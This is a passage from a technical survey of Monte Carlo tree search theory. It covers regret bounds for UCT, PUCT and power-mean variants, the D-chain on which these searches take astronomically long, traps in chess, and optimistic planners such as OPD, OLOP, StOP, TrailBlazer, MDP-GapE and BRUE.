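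V̂(s) = (Σ_a (N(s, a)/N(s)) × Q̂(s, a)^p)^(1/p)

The power mean is the ordinary average when p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. After one visit to each action in state Y, the estimates are 6 and 1. Their power mean is 3.5 for p = 1, about 4.3 for p = 2 and about 5.7 for p = 16, while the true value is 6.

An earlier analysis, *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), combined power means with the logarithmic bonus. Its bound includes a term of order (K(C² log n + N₀)/n)^(1/p), where N₀ is the same waiting time, and this term shrinks more slowly for larger p. Dam and colleagues use the polynomial bonus and prove the n^(−1/2) rate for power means in general. Their theorem shows no advantage for p = 2 over the ordinary average, so the only evidence for preferring it is experimental.

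One of their test problems is FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes. The agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The table gives the average discounted reward over 1,000 runs on a 4 × 4 grid, with a reported margin of about 0.02.

| Simulations per move | UCT | Polynomial bonus, p = 1 | Polynomial bonus, p = 2 |
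|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 32,768 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The power mean helps most at small budgets, and its advantage disappears as the budget grows. The original UCT does about as well as the version with the corrected bonus and ordinary averages, so the flaw in its proof makes no visible difference here.

*Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025) extends the method to continuous actions, such as steering angles. The algorithm repeatedly splits the range of actions in half and explores the promising parts more finely. The error falls as n^(−ζ) for some ζ below 1/2, provided that, near the best action, similar actions have similar values. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) obtains the n^(−1/2) rate for a risk-averse planner, but the constant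 grows exponentially with the degree of risk aversion.

### Constants that depend on depth and gaps

None of these rates gives a number of simulations until someone works out the constant in front of n^(−1/2). Chang made part of it explicit for the deterministic theorem. Counting only the factors that come from the problem itself, he puts the error at order

(HK / Δ²) × n^(−1/2)

where Δ is now the smallest gap at any level of the tree. For ten levels, two actions and a gap of 0.1, bringing this down to 0.1 takes 400 million simulations.

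Chang compares this with a much cruder method that treats every complete policy as one arm of a single UCB1 bandit. Payoffs from the same policy are independent and have a fixed mean, so the error is O(ln n / n) with no gap in the proof, but the constant grows with the number of policies. His example is a deterministic problem with two actions and 15 steps, which has 32,768 action sequences. If all remaining constants are 1, the crude method's bound becomes the smaller one after about 480 million simulations. Chang argues that the theory doesn't yet explain why tree search works as well as it does, though he does not recommend the crude method in practice.

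His formula also leaves out the constants in the bonus, which grow much faster with depth. Let c be the bonus coefficient β^(1/ξ) at one level. By the formulas in the proof by Shah and colleagues, the coefficient one level up is at least roughly 8RKc⁶/Δ², where R bounds the size of the payoffs. With R = 1, K = 2 actions and a gap Δ of 0.1, a coefficient of 1 becomes 1,600 one level up and about 3 × 10²² two levels up. The bonus would then exceed the whole range of payoffs until a node had received about 10⁸⁹ visits, and for most of that time the search would sample both actions almost equally. Much of this growth may come from loose bounds in the proof, but the guarantee applies only when the bonus is large enough.

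A user also cannot calculate the required bonus in advance, because it depends on the unknown gaps. The theorem of Dam and colleagues has the same limitation, because the exploration constant it requires depends on the smallest gap. In their experiments they chose the constant directly, so it may not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

Random transitions can make the constant depend on the number of states as well. Chang points out that an action may lead to a state of very high value with very small probability. The search must try the action enough times to reach that state repeatedly and estimate its value. If every possible transition has probability at least q, he expects the error bound to grow by a factor of up to 1/q or the number of states, whichever is smaller. For q = 0.001 and a large state space, that could mean a thousand times the error at the same budget, or a million times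 the simulations for the same error. Sparse sampling avoids this dependence because a state too rare to appear among its samples contributes little to the average, even if its value is as high as the reward bound allows.

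## The chain on which UCT and AlphaZero's search take astronomically long

UCT's regret bound includes a waiting time, N₀, that is finite on every problem but of unspecified length. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) built a simple deterministic problem, the D-chain, on which this wait takes more simulations than any computer could ever run. Yet checking every leaf of a tree of the same depth takes only minutes.

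### A tempting exit at every step

The planner starts at the beginning of a chain of D steps. At each step it can take an exit or move on. The first exit gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to the last, which gives 0. Moving on D times in a row gives a reward of 1, the highest in the problem. With D = 32, the first three exits give about 0.97, 0.94 and 0.91.

Until the search reaches the end of the chain, every reward it has found beyond an exit is lower than the reward at that exit. Leaving at once therefore always has the higher average reward, and only the exploration bonus can make the search go further.

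### How the delay compounds

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof. Their argument is easiest to follow for a variant of UCT that Coquelin and Munos proposed, with the bonus

√(√(visits to the parent) / visits to the child)

The square root grows faster than UCT's logarithm, so this variant explores more.

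Let m_d be the number of simulations that have moved on at least d times, so that m₀ is the total number. Consider the moment just before the search reaches the end for the first time. On the next simulation it will move on at every step, so at every step the index for moving on must be at least as high as the index for the exit. After d − 1 moves, the exit's average is exactly 1 − d/D. The average for moving on is at most 1 − (d + 1)/D, because the next exit is the best reward the search has found beyond this point. The bonus for moving on must make up the difference, which is at least 1/D:

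√(√m_{d−1} / m_d) ≥ 1/D

Rearranging gives

m_{d−1} ≥ (m_d / D²)²

With u_d = m_d/D⁴, the inequality becomes u_{d−1} ≥ u_d², so each step back towards the root at least squares the value. If u_d is at least 2 at some step d, the value at the root is at least 2^(2^d), which is doubly exponential in d.

Squaring makes a number below 1 smaller, so the argument needs a step that already has at least 2D⁴ visits. The 2007 proof started from two visits at the last step, which is far too few, and an error in adding up the powers of D hid the problem. Orseau and Munos use a different argument to show that there are enough visits. Because the exit has the better average, the search moves on only when the bonus for moving on is larger, so it must have moved on less often than it has taken the exit. The number of visits therefore at least doubles with each step back towards the root, and starting from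 one visit at the last step gives m_d ≥ 2^(D−1−d).

For D = 32, D⁴ is 2²⁰. Doubling gives step 10 at least 2²¹ visits, which is 2D⁴, and ten squarings then give 2¹⁰²⁴. The search needs at least that many simulations, about 10³⁰⁸, before it reaches the reward at the end of the chain. By comparison, a full binary tree of this depth has 2³² leaves, about 4.3 billion.

For general D, the lower bound is 2^(2^k), where k is D − 2 − 4 log₂ D rounded down. It exceeds the number of leaves only when D is at least 26. Orseau and Munos's numerical examples for slightly shorter chains are larger than their formulas give. For example, they print 2¹⁰²⁴ for D = 25, but the formula gives 2¹⁶.

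A planner that takes the first exit of the 32-step chain loses only 1/32, which many users would accept. But if every exit's reward is halved, taking the first exit loses more than 0.5, and the same derivation gives a lower bound of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ simulations for D = 40.

Shah and colleagues used a bonus of the same form when they repaired the analysis of UCT, and they proved that its error shrinks as n^(−1/2). That rate is compatible with the slow search on this chain because the constant in front of it can be huge. After 2¹⁰²⁴ simulations on the 32-step chain, the average payoff at the root is still at least 1/32 too low, so with this bonus an error bound of the form C/√n can hold only if C is at least 2⁵⁰⁷, or about 10¹⁵². Their theorem also requires a much larger coefficient on the bonus than the one used here.

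### A tower of exponentials for UCT

With UCT's own bonus, √(2 ln m_{d−1} / m_d), the same comparison gives

m_{d−1} ≥ exp(m_d / (2D²))

Going back towards the root, the number of visits each step needs is now exponential, instead of quadratic, in the number needed by the next step down the chain. Here too this growth begins only once a step has enough visits, and 4D³ is sufficient. For D = 32, doubling reaches that level, 131,072 visits, at step 14. Step 13 then needs at least e⁶⁴ visits, about 6 × 10²⁷, and step 12 needs a number with more than 10²⁴ digits. The exponential growth is repeated twelve more times to reach the root.

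The search gets about halfway along the chain and then practically stops. By these inequalities, UCT needs at least 9 million simulations to reach step 16 and at least 10¹⁸⁸³ to reach step 17, even though a full binary tree of depth 17 has only 131,072 leaves.

UCT eventually reaches the end. *Agent-UCT* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) proves that the cumulative regret of a UCT-type rule grows only logarithmically on any finite tree with fixed rewards. The result includes ordinary UCT as a special case, and its proof was checked with the proof assistant Lean. However, each level of the tree adds another nested exponential to the constants in the bound, so the upper bound on the waiting time is also a tower of exponentials.

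### The same chain under AlphaZero's rule

AlphaZero selects actions with PUCT, a rule derived from a bandit algorithm by Rosin. Its bonus for an action is

c_puct × P × √(visits to the parent) / (1 + visits to the action)

where P is the probability that the prior policy gives to the action and c_puct is a constant that sets the amount of exploration. Orseau and Munos assume that the prior gives both actions a probability of ½ and write c for c_puct × P. The bonus for moving on must again exceed the exit's bonus by at least 1/D, which gives

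m_{d−1} ≥ (m_d / (cD))²

Visits still at least double at each step back towards the root. The squaring now starts once a step has 2c²D² visits, fewer than the 2D⁴ needed before, so more squarings follow. For D = 32 and c = 2, the threshold is 8,192 visits. Step 19 reaches it, and nineteen squarings give 2^(2¹⁹), or 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸.

| Method | Lower bound on m_{d−1} | Simulations or leaves for D = 32 |
|---|---|---|
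| Square-root bonus | (m_d / D²)² | at least 2¹⁰²⁴, about 10³⁰⁸ |
| PUCT, c = 2 | (m_d / (cD))² | at least 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸, about 10¹⁵⁷⁸²⁶ |
| UCT | exp(m_d / (2D²)) | at least 14 nested exponentials |
| Checking every leaf | – | 2³², about 4.3 billion |

These bounds require each action's value to be a plain average of the rewards found below it, with no value network. They also require the search to try the exit first at every new node and to prefer it in a tie. If the search tried moving on first, UCT's first simulation would run straight to the end of the chain, but a planner cannot know in advance which order will work better.

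For the search to take this long, the program must also keep revisiting the same exits. If an exit ends the episode, a program that marks finished branches can close each exit after one visit and reach the end after trying all 32. Orseau and Munos rule this out by letting the tree continue forever below every exit. A large subtree whose leaves all give the same reward has a similar effect, because the program must check every leaf before closing it.

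### What a good prior or value network changes

If the prior gives moving on a probability of 0.9 at every step, with c_puct = 4 as before, visits need to grow by a factor of only 1/0.9 at each step back towards the root. Over 32 steps that is a factor of about 29, far below the roughly 26,500 visits at which the required number starts to square at each step, so the proof no longer gives an astronomical bound. With a prior of 0.1 for moving on, the bound rises to at least 2^(2²⁸).

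An accurate value network also removes the difficulty. If it scores the position beyond the first exit above 31/32, moving on looks better from the start. The network must be accurate enough to distinguish that position's value from 31/32, and to make the corresponding distinction at later steps.

AlphaZero learns both kinds of guidance from games it plays using search. On the chain, a search that keeps taking the first exit would train the prior to favour that exit, which would make the next search worse. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes a related weakness in games such as Chomp, where AlphaZero falls short of exact play, plausibly because of its usual training signal. Adding another training target brought its moves much closer to those of an exact solver.

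*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) gives a guarantee for Levin tree search that depends directly on the prior. The method expands nodes in increasing order of depth divided by the prior probability of the path, and the number of expansions needed to reach a goal is at most roughly this ratio at the goal. On the 32-step chain, that is fewer than 1,000 expansions if the prior gives each correct action a probability of 0.9, and about 140 billion if the prior is uniform. The method does not use rewards to guide the search, so the rewards at the chain's exits do not divert it. It applies to deterministic problems in which the program can recognise a goal, so it cannot simply replace PUCT.

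*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes reward-guided methods such as AlphaZero as greedy, because they spend most of their time below the first node with a high reward. A prior alone can also be a poor guide. In one of the paper's examples, a binary tree of depth 100 has 1,000 marked nodes halfway down, and the solution lies below one of them. Levin tree search with an uninformative prior may need 2⁹⁹ visits, while a program that first finds the marked nodes and then searches below each needs about 1,001 × 2⁵¹.

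### Repairs and what they cost

In an ordinary bandit, an arm's average plus its bonus is very likely to exceed the arm's true mean. On the chain, this sum for the action of moving on stays below that action's true value of 1 for almost the whole search. Coquelin and Munos proposed three ways to restore valid upper bounds.

The first is a bonus that grows by a factor of about 1 + √2 with each level of the tree below a node, to allow for the time deeper nodes need to settle. With high probability, the cumulative regret after n simulations is then at most of order (1 + √2)^D × √n, apart from logarithmic factors and a term of order 3^D that does not depend on n. The dependence on depth is now a single exponential, but the search no longer does better on easy problems. If all leaves on one side of the root have reward 0 and all those on the other side have reward 1, it still samples both sides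 almost equally for a time exponential in D. For D = 32, the regret bound falls below the trivial bound of 1 per simulation only after about 7 × 10²⁶ simulations.

Flat UCB treats every leaf as a separate arm. An inner node takes the highest upper bound among its children, so the search always goes to the leaf with the highest upper bound. With high probability, the total regret stays below a constant of order (2^D/Δ) × ln(2^D/Δ²), however long the search runs, where Δ is the gap between the best leaf and the next best. The 32-step chain would take fewer than 10¹⁵ simulations even with random payoffs. The disadvantage is that the search must try every leaf, even in a branch where everything looks bad, because one leaf gives no information about its neighbours.

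The third method, the Bandit Algorithm for Smooth Trees (BAST), uses similarity between neighbouring leaves. The user supplies a number δ_d for each depth d, and the guarantee requires that all leaves below an optimal node at that depth lie within δ_d of the best. A branch's average plus δ_d and a confidence term is then another valid upper bound on its value, and BAST uses whichever bound is lower. This lets it abandon a poor branch without trying every leaf. BAST is roughly UCT when δ_d is zero and becomes flat UCB when δ_d is infinite.

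Coquelin and Munos tested BAST by searching for the maximum of a noisy function with a broad hill of height 0.9 and a narrow peak of height 1. The tree divided the range into 2¹⁷ intervals. After 10 million simulations, UCT was stuck on the broad hill. BAST did better than UCT and flat UCB when δ matched the steepness of the function, and a somewhat smaller value worked better still. A user who does not know how smooth the problem is must guess δ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low. BAST offers no advantage on the D-chain. The last exit gives a reward of 0 and the end gives 1, so every node along the chain has leaves with both rewards below it, and δ_d must be 1 everywhere.

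Later methods add randomness instead of larger bonuses. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024) ran UCT on a 10-step chain, and it kept recommending the first exit, worth 0.9. MENTS, an older algorithm that also rewards the planner for acting randomly, found the end quickly. But when they lowered the reward at the end to 0.5, making the first exit the best choice, MENTS recommended moving on because the longer path offered more opportunities to act randomly.

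Painter and colleagues' own algorithm, Boltzmann Tree Search, chooses actions at random, favoring those with higher estimated values, and backs up the highest value instead of the average. They proved that its expected simple regret falls exponentially with the number of simulations, but the rate depends on the problem. On the 32-step chain, with the temperature parameter set to 1, the search continues along the chain almost half the time at each step. It would need about 7 billion simulations on average to reach the end, slightly more than the number of leaves.

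### Traps in chess and Go

Some chess positions mislead UCT in a similar way. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, define a level-k trap as the position after a bad move that lets the opponent force a win in k of the opponent's own moves. In their sample of 200 grandmaster games, about 12 percent of the positions after 47 moves, counting both players' moves, offered the player a move into a trap of level 5 or less.

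They then gave UCT about as much computation as an exhaustive minimax search needs to find the trap. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the move into the trap should score −1. The table gives UCT's estimates in one position for each level.

| Trap level | UCT's best move | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
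| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT could barely distinguish a lost position from its best option. Starting the search inside the trap, with ten times the computation minimax needed, did not reliably help. In the level-5 case, UCT spent about 70 percent of its time searching deeper than level 5, although the forced win was closer than that.

Averaging makes such mistakes slow to correct. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) calculates that if a node has averaged 0.2 over 10,000 visits when the search finds a winning line, it takes about 16,700 consecutive wins to raise the average to 0.7. The paper also reports that 52 percent of 50 grandmaster games contained at least one milder trap, in which a wrong move loses a significant advantage instead of the game.

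Go suited UCT much better. Players win by surrounding territory across the whole board, so a single move rarely leads to a sudden end. Exhaustive search was impractical. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives about 200 legal moves in a typical Go position, compared with 35 in chess, and describes older methods of evaluating territory as slow. UCT could look deeper by concentrating on a few moves, and random games played to the end gave a useful estimate of who was ahead. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that worst-case bounds do not explain this success.

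In their experiments on artificial games, they hid a winning plan for one player in a binary tree and measured how long UCT took to find it. The time grew roughly as 2.37^(d/2), where d is the depth of the last move that the player had to get right. This growth is exponential, but far slower than on the D-chain.

Simple changes can also deal with some traps. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that slightly better rollouts were enough in Breakthrough, a board game in which each side tries to get a piece across the board. Even with random rollouts, a version of the search that marks solved positions handled shallow traps. AlphaZero's superhuman chess shows that a search that averages can still play strongly when a good network guides it.

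More exploration does not always help. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, used the chess engine Stockfish to classify moves as winning or losing. In 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled, more than 90 percent of the alternatives to the best move reversed the expected result. They then built artificial games in which every wrong move in such a position loses. In these games, UCT chose the right move less often as its budget grew from 10 to 100,000 simulations, whatever the size of the exploration bonus. They also proved that a very large bonus can cause this decline even when every position is evaluated perfectly, because the search spreads out evenly and the averages of good and bad moves become almost equal.

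Nguyen and Ramanujan argue that a single hidden leaf, as on the D-chain, cannot occur in a two-player game like theirs, because a winning plan must answer every reply and so leads to a very large number of winning leaves. This argument is weaker for a forcing line in chess, where the opponent has only one legal reply at each step, so the line can be as narrow as the chain.

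## Optimistic planning: bounds that depend on how many plans are nearly optimal

Optimistic planning avoids UCT's trouble on the D-chain by using an upper bound that is never below the true value. *From Bandits to Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Munos, 2014) describes the idea as following the best policy for the most favourable environment that the observations still allow. *Optimistic planning of deterministic systems* (Hren and Munos, 2008) applied it to problems with deterministic rewards and transitions, in an algorithm called OPD. According to *Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (Leurent and Maillard), OPD was the first algorithm of this family to have a polynomial regret bound.

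### Expanding the most promising leaf

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. A leaf at depth d stands for a sequence of d actions, and u is the discounted reward collected along it. All later rewards together add at least 0 and at most γ^d/(1 − γ), so the value v of the best plan through that leaf satisfies

u ≤ v ≤ b, where b = u + γ^d/(1 − γ)

OPD always expands the leaf with the highest b, calling the model once for each action to add the leaf's children. When the budget runs out, it takes the first action on the path with the highest u.

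Under this rule, OPD only expands a node at depth d if the best plan through it has a value within γ^d/(1 − γ) of the optimal value v*. Some leaf of the tree always lies on an optimal path, and its b is at least v*. OPD expands the leaf with the highest b, so that leaf's b is at least v* too. Its u is lower than its b by γ^d/(1 − γ), so u is at least v* − γ^d/(1 − γ). Its v is at least u, so the same bound holds for v.

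The same inequality bounds the loss. If the deepest expanded node is at depth D, its u is within γ^D/(1 − γ) of v*. The path that OPD chooses has a u at least as high as this node's, and the value of its first action is no lower than that u. The loss is therefore at most γ^D/(1 − γ), which a user can calculate as soon as the search stops.

### The branching factor κ

The depth the search reaches depends on how many nodes pass the test. Call a node at depth d near-optimal if its best plan has a value within γ^d/(1 − γ) of the optimum. Let κ be the smallest number such that, for some constant C, there are at most Cκ^d near-optimal nodes at each depth d. κ lies between 1 and the number of actions K, and it acts as the branching factor of the near-optimal part of the tree.

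Expanding every such node above depth D takes at most C(1 + κ + … + κ^(D−1)) expansions, which is of order κ^D if κ exceeds 1. After n expansions the search has therefore reached a depth of about log n / log κ, and the simple regret is of order

γ^(log n / log κ) = n^(−log(1/γ) / log κ)

Reaching a loss of ε takes about (1/ε)^(log κ / log(1/γ)) expansions. If κ is 1, the depth grows in proportion to n and the loss falls exponentially.

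For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, small changes in κ make a large difference. The last column of the table keeps the factor 1/(1 − γ) and the sum over depths, with C = 1. The search must then reach depth 44.

| κ | Expansions, ignoring constants | Expansions, with constants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 million | 18 trillion |
| 1.5 | 7,000 | 110 million |
| 1.1 | 8 | 650 |

With two actions, κ = 2 is the worst case. The 4 million figure matches the lower bound from the hidden-leaf problem, and 18 trillion is the size of the whole tree. Unlike UCT on the chain, OPD cannot be much slower than uniform search, though it can be as slow.

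### Easy and hard problems for optimism

Suppose the best plan earns 1 at every step, and any departure from it cuts all later rewards to 0.5. With γ = 0.9, a sequence that leaves the best path passes the test only if it does so within its last six actions. At most 64 nodes at any depth pass, so κ = 1 and C = 64. The bound for a loss of 0.1 is then about 2,800 expansions, but OPD needs only about 45, because the leaf on the best path always has the highest b and OPD therefore expands only nodes on that path.

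If all rewards are equal, κ equals K and the bound is at its worst, even though every plan is optimal. A more serious problem is that in most board games, rewards come only at the end. Until the search finds a reward, all leaves at the same depth have the same b, so OPD becomes breadth-first search.

Nobody knows κ before solving the problem. OPD can run without it, but a user cannot work out in advance how large a budget will be enough. The loss bound γ^D/(1 − γ) is more useful in practice because it depends only on γ and the depth D that the search reached.

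OPD requires the value of the largest possible reward, which appears in the formula for b. *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* (Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues, 2019) removes this requirement by comparing only nodes at the same depth, where the unknown term is the same for all. Its noise-free planner works down the tree, expanding the h_max/h nodes with the highest u at each depth h. Here h_max is n divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With a budget of 10,000 expansions, the planner expands up to 510 nodes at depth 2, up to 102 at depth 10 and one at depth 1,021. Its regret matches OPD's apart from logarithmic factors.

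### Noisy rewards and fixed plans

In 2010 Bubeck and Munos introduced open-loop optimistic planning (OLOP), which extends the method to random rewards and transitions. An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions that the planner fixes in advance, whatever states they lead to. OLOP divides its budget into trajectories of equal length. For each sequence, it adds up the discounted upper confidence bounds on the rewards and assumes the maximum reward for every step after the sequence ends. It then simulates the sequence with the highest total.

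Noise adds less computation than one might expect, because sequences that begin with the same actions share samples. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, so the planner needs only about γ^(2t)/ε² samples of it. With κ^t near-optimal sequences of length t, the samples needed at that depth number about (κγ²)^t/ε². If κγ² is below 1, the first few depths dominate and the total is about 1/ε². If κγ² is above 1, the deepest level dominates. There γ^t is about ε, so the total is about κ^t, as it would be without noise. OLOP accordingly needs about

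(1/ε)^max(2, log κ / log(1/γ))

calls, apart from logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.9 the change comes at κ = 1.23. Ignoring constants, noise leaves the 7,000 for κ = 1.5 as it was and raises the 8 for κ = 1.1 to 100.

Bubeck and Munos also proved a minimax lower bound, which limits what any planner can achieve on the hardest problem. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* reports that the bound for open-loop planning is of order (1/ε)^(log K / log(1/γ)) if γ√K exceeds 1, and 1/ε² otherwise. OLOP's guarantee with κ = K matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, so a better exponent is possible only on easier problems.

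Leurent and Maillard (2019), in *Practical Open-Loop Optimistic Planning*, found that OLOP explores far too evenly when the budget is small. Its confidence bound on a reward can exceed 1, the highest reward possible. With 1,000 trajectories and an average reward of 0.5, for example, the bound stays above 1 until a reward has 56 samples. While the bound is above 1, adding another action to a sequence raises the sequence's upper bound instead of lowering it. OLOP corrects for this by using the lowest bound among a sequence and its prefixes, but this gives all sequences with the same first action the same score, so the planner samples them uniformly.

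Their version, KL-OLOP, uses a tighter confidence bound that never exceeds 1. It keeps the same asymptotic guarantee and performed about ten times better in their experiments. They also made both algorithms practical to run by storing only the nodes on or next to the trajectories already tried. With γ = 0.9, those 1,000 trajectories are 33 steps long, and the original OLOP would update a tree with 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) leaves after each one.

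Bartlett and colleagues extended their scale-free approach to noisy rewards in PlaTγPOOS, which requires deterministic transitions. OLOP can fail if the user underestimates the range of rewards or noise, and it wastes samples if the user overestimates it. PlaTγPOOS doesn't need to be given either range. It samples each reward γ² times as often as the reward one step earlier, because later rewards have less weight, and it learns exponentially faster than OLOP when there happens to be no noise.

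OLOP allows random transitions, but its guarantee compares the result only with the best fixed sequence of actions. Hren (2012) points out that the best fixed sequence may be worse than a plan that reacts to what happens. Suppose action A gives an immediate reward of 0.6 and ends the problem. Action B flips a coin, shows the result and then gives a reward of 1 for naming it correctly at the next step. With γ = 0.9, B is worth 0.9 to a planner that can see the coin before naming it. Every fixed sequence that begins with B is worth only 0.45, so OLOP chooses A and gets 0.3 less than the optimal value, however large its budget.

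### Planning for every outcome

A closed-loop policy needs an action for every state that might occur, so it is a tree instead of a sequence. *Optimistic planning in Markov decision processes using a generative model*, by Szörényi, Kedenburg and Munos, introduces StOP, a planner that applies optimism to these trees. StOP keeps upper and lower bounds on the value of each partial policy and repeatedly extends a promising one until it can return an action that is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. This takes about (1/ε)^(2 + log κ / log(1/γ)) calls to the generative model, where κ lies between 1 and KN, and N is the largest number of next states an action can lead to.

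StOP uses few samples but a great deal of other computation. If each state has two actions and each action has two possible next states, a policy that covers five steps ends in 32 possible situations. Extending it by one step means choosing one of two actions in each situation, which creates 2³², or about 4.3 billion, new policies.

A planner that samples can even do better than one that is given every probability. Szörényi and colleagues consider a problem where only the root offers a choice of actions. StOP needs about 1/ε² samples there, as does averaging random trajectories. An optimistic planner from 2012 that knows all the probabilities works through the branches one by one. If every transition has N equally likely outcomes, it needs about (1/ε)^(log N / log(1/γ)) steps. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and N = 2, that is about 4 million steps, compared with 100 samples for StOP, again ignoring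 constants.

TrailBlazer, by Grill and colleagues, estimates the value of the current state without storing policies. Each node receives a request for an estimate with a given variance and bias. At a chance node, the algorithm averages over sampled next states. At a decision node, it compares the actions using rough estimates and discards any action whose upper bound falls below another's lower bound. Once a single action remains, the algorithm estimates only that action's value to the requested variance and bias. It abandons optimism because repeatedly balancing the upper bounds of all actions would require too many samples.

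Its bound for finite N is about (1/ε)^max(2, log(Nκ) / log(1/γ)). When N is infinite, the bound is (1/ε)^(2+d), where d measures how hard the near-optimal nodes are to identify. If the gap between the best and second-best action stays above some fixed size along near-optimal policies, d is 0 and planning takes about as many samples as estimating a single average. On harder problems, d can be infinite.

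Grill and colleagues call TrailBlazer easy to implement and computationally efficient. In *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity*, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues report that their own planner, MDP-GapE, finished on a test problem with five actions, two next states per action and γ = 0.7, but TrailBlazer did not. At the root, MDP-GapE compares the apparent best action with its strongest challenger and simulates whichever has the less certain value. Below the root, it chooses actions optimistically. It stops once the challenger's upper bound is no more than ε above the apparent best action's lower bound.

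They ran it on 200 random problems for each tolerance, with 100,000 states in each problem.

| Tolerance ε | Median calls | Most calls | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,600 | 18,000 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 73,000 | 200,000 | 0.0052 |
| 0.2 | 500,000 | 2.3 million | 0 |

The number of calls in the hardest cases grew roughly as (1/ε)³, while the theorem allows about (1/ε)^8.4. The losses were also far smaller than the tolerances. But these runs used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires, so the theorem does not cover them. At the strictest tolerance, the median was 500,000 calls, just enough to sample every state–action pair in the problem once. Jonsson and colleagues acknowledge that such planners are meant for problems with far more states.

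The next table compares the planners, with L for log(1/γ) and H for the planning depth. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Planner | Setting | Bound on calls | Can it be run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPD | No randomness | (1/ε)^(log κ / L) | Yes |
| OLOP | Random, fixed plans only | (1/ε)^max(2, log κ / L) | Yes, but nearly uniform at small budgets |
| KL-OLOP | Same as OLOP | Same as OLOP | Yes |
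| PlaTγPOOS | Random rewards only | Same as OLOP, near OPD at low noise | Yes |
| StOP | Random, up to N next states | (1/ε)^(2 + log κ / L) | Too many policies |
| TrailBlazer | Random, any number of next states | (1/ε)^max(2, log(Nκ) / L) for finite N | Did not finish in a small test |
| MDP-GapE | Random, up to N next states | (KN)^H / max(gap, ε)² | Yes, with narrower intervals |

The definition of κ varies between rows, but some of the differences don't change its value. Leurent and Maillard count sequences within 2γ^(d+1)/(1 − γ) of the optimum, while Bartlett and colleagues' general definition allows 3γ^d/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.9, tripling the tolerance is equivalent to testing a node's ancestor about eleven steps higher. Each ancestor has at most K¹¹ descendants at that distance, so κ stays the same, although C can grow by a factor of about 2,000 for two actions.

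The definitions for random transitions differ more. StOP's κ counts both actions and next states, whereas TrailBlazer's counts only actions and is multiplied in the bound by N, the number of next states. A smaller κ in one paper therefore does not show that its planner is better. With two actions, two next states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, StOP's bound ranges from 100 calls to about 10¹⁵ as its κ goes from 1 to 4, and TrailBlazer's ranges from 4 million to about 10¹³ as its κ goes from 1 to 2.

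### The case against cumulative regret in planning

UCT chooses actions with a rule designed to keep cumulative regret low, but planning requires low simple regret. Domshlak and Feldman (2013), in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue that this mismatch makes UCT a poor default for planning, partly because sampling all arms equally eventually gives lower simple regret than UCB1 in an ordinary bandit.

However, the tests on random game trees showed that equal sampling at every node does not solve the problem. Feldman and Domshlak (2014), in *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes*, trace the difficulty to two conflicting tasks, for which UCB1 uses the same choices. The search should try all the actions at a node to find the best one, but it should almost always take the best action to give the nodes above an accurate value.

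Their planner, BRUE, separates the tasks. It first runs a simulation with uniformly random actions. From each state along this path, it makes a second run in which it always takes the action that currently looks best, drawing next states from the frequencies seen so far. Only the results of these second runs update the action values. In state Y of the small tree, random exploration reveals that one action gives a reward of 6 and the other 1, so the node above then receives 6 instead of a mixture of the two.

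They prove that BRUE's simple regret is at most a constant times exp(−bn) after n simulations, with

b = Δ² / (9K²H²(196KN)^(H−1))

where Δ is the gap at the root. For ten steps, two actions, two next states and a gap of 0.1, b is about 2.5 × 10⁻³². Including the constant in front, the bound says nothing until about 2 × 10³⁴ simulations, although the tree has only about a million paths. Feldman and Domshlak say that tighter analysis could reduce the constants considerably.

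They also analyse a simpler scheme that takes random actions and credits each result to every policy consistent with it. By the same kind of calculation, its bound becomes informative after about 60 billion simulations, but the program would have to keep a separate average for each of 2¹⁰²³ policies.

BRUE does better in experiments than its constants suggest. One test was the sailing problem from the original UCT experiments, in which a boat crosses a grid. On grids from 5 × 5 to 40 × 40, with 1,000 random starting states, BRUE had clearly lower simple regret than UCT, which hardly improved with time even on the smallest grid. A hybrid that explored with UCB1 but kept BRUE's separate estimates also beat UCT, and did slightly better than BRUE on the smaller grids. BRUE's advantage therefore seems to come more from how it estimates values than from exploring uniformly.

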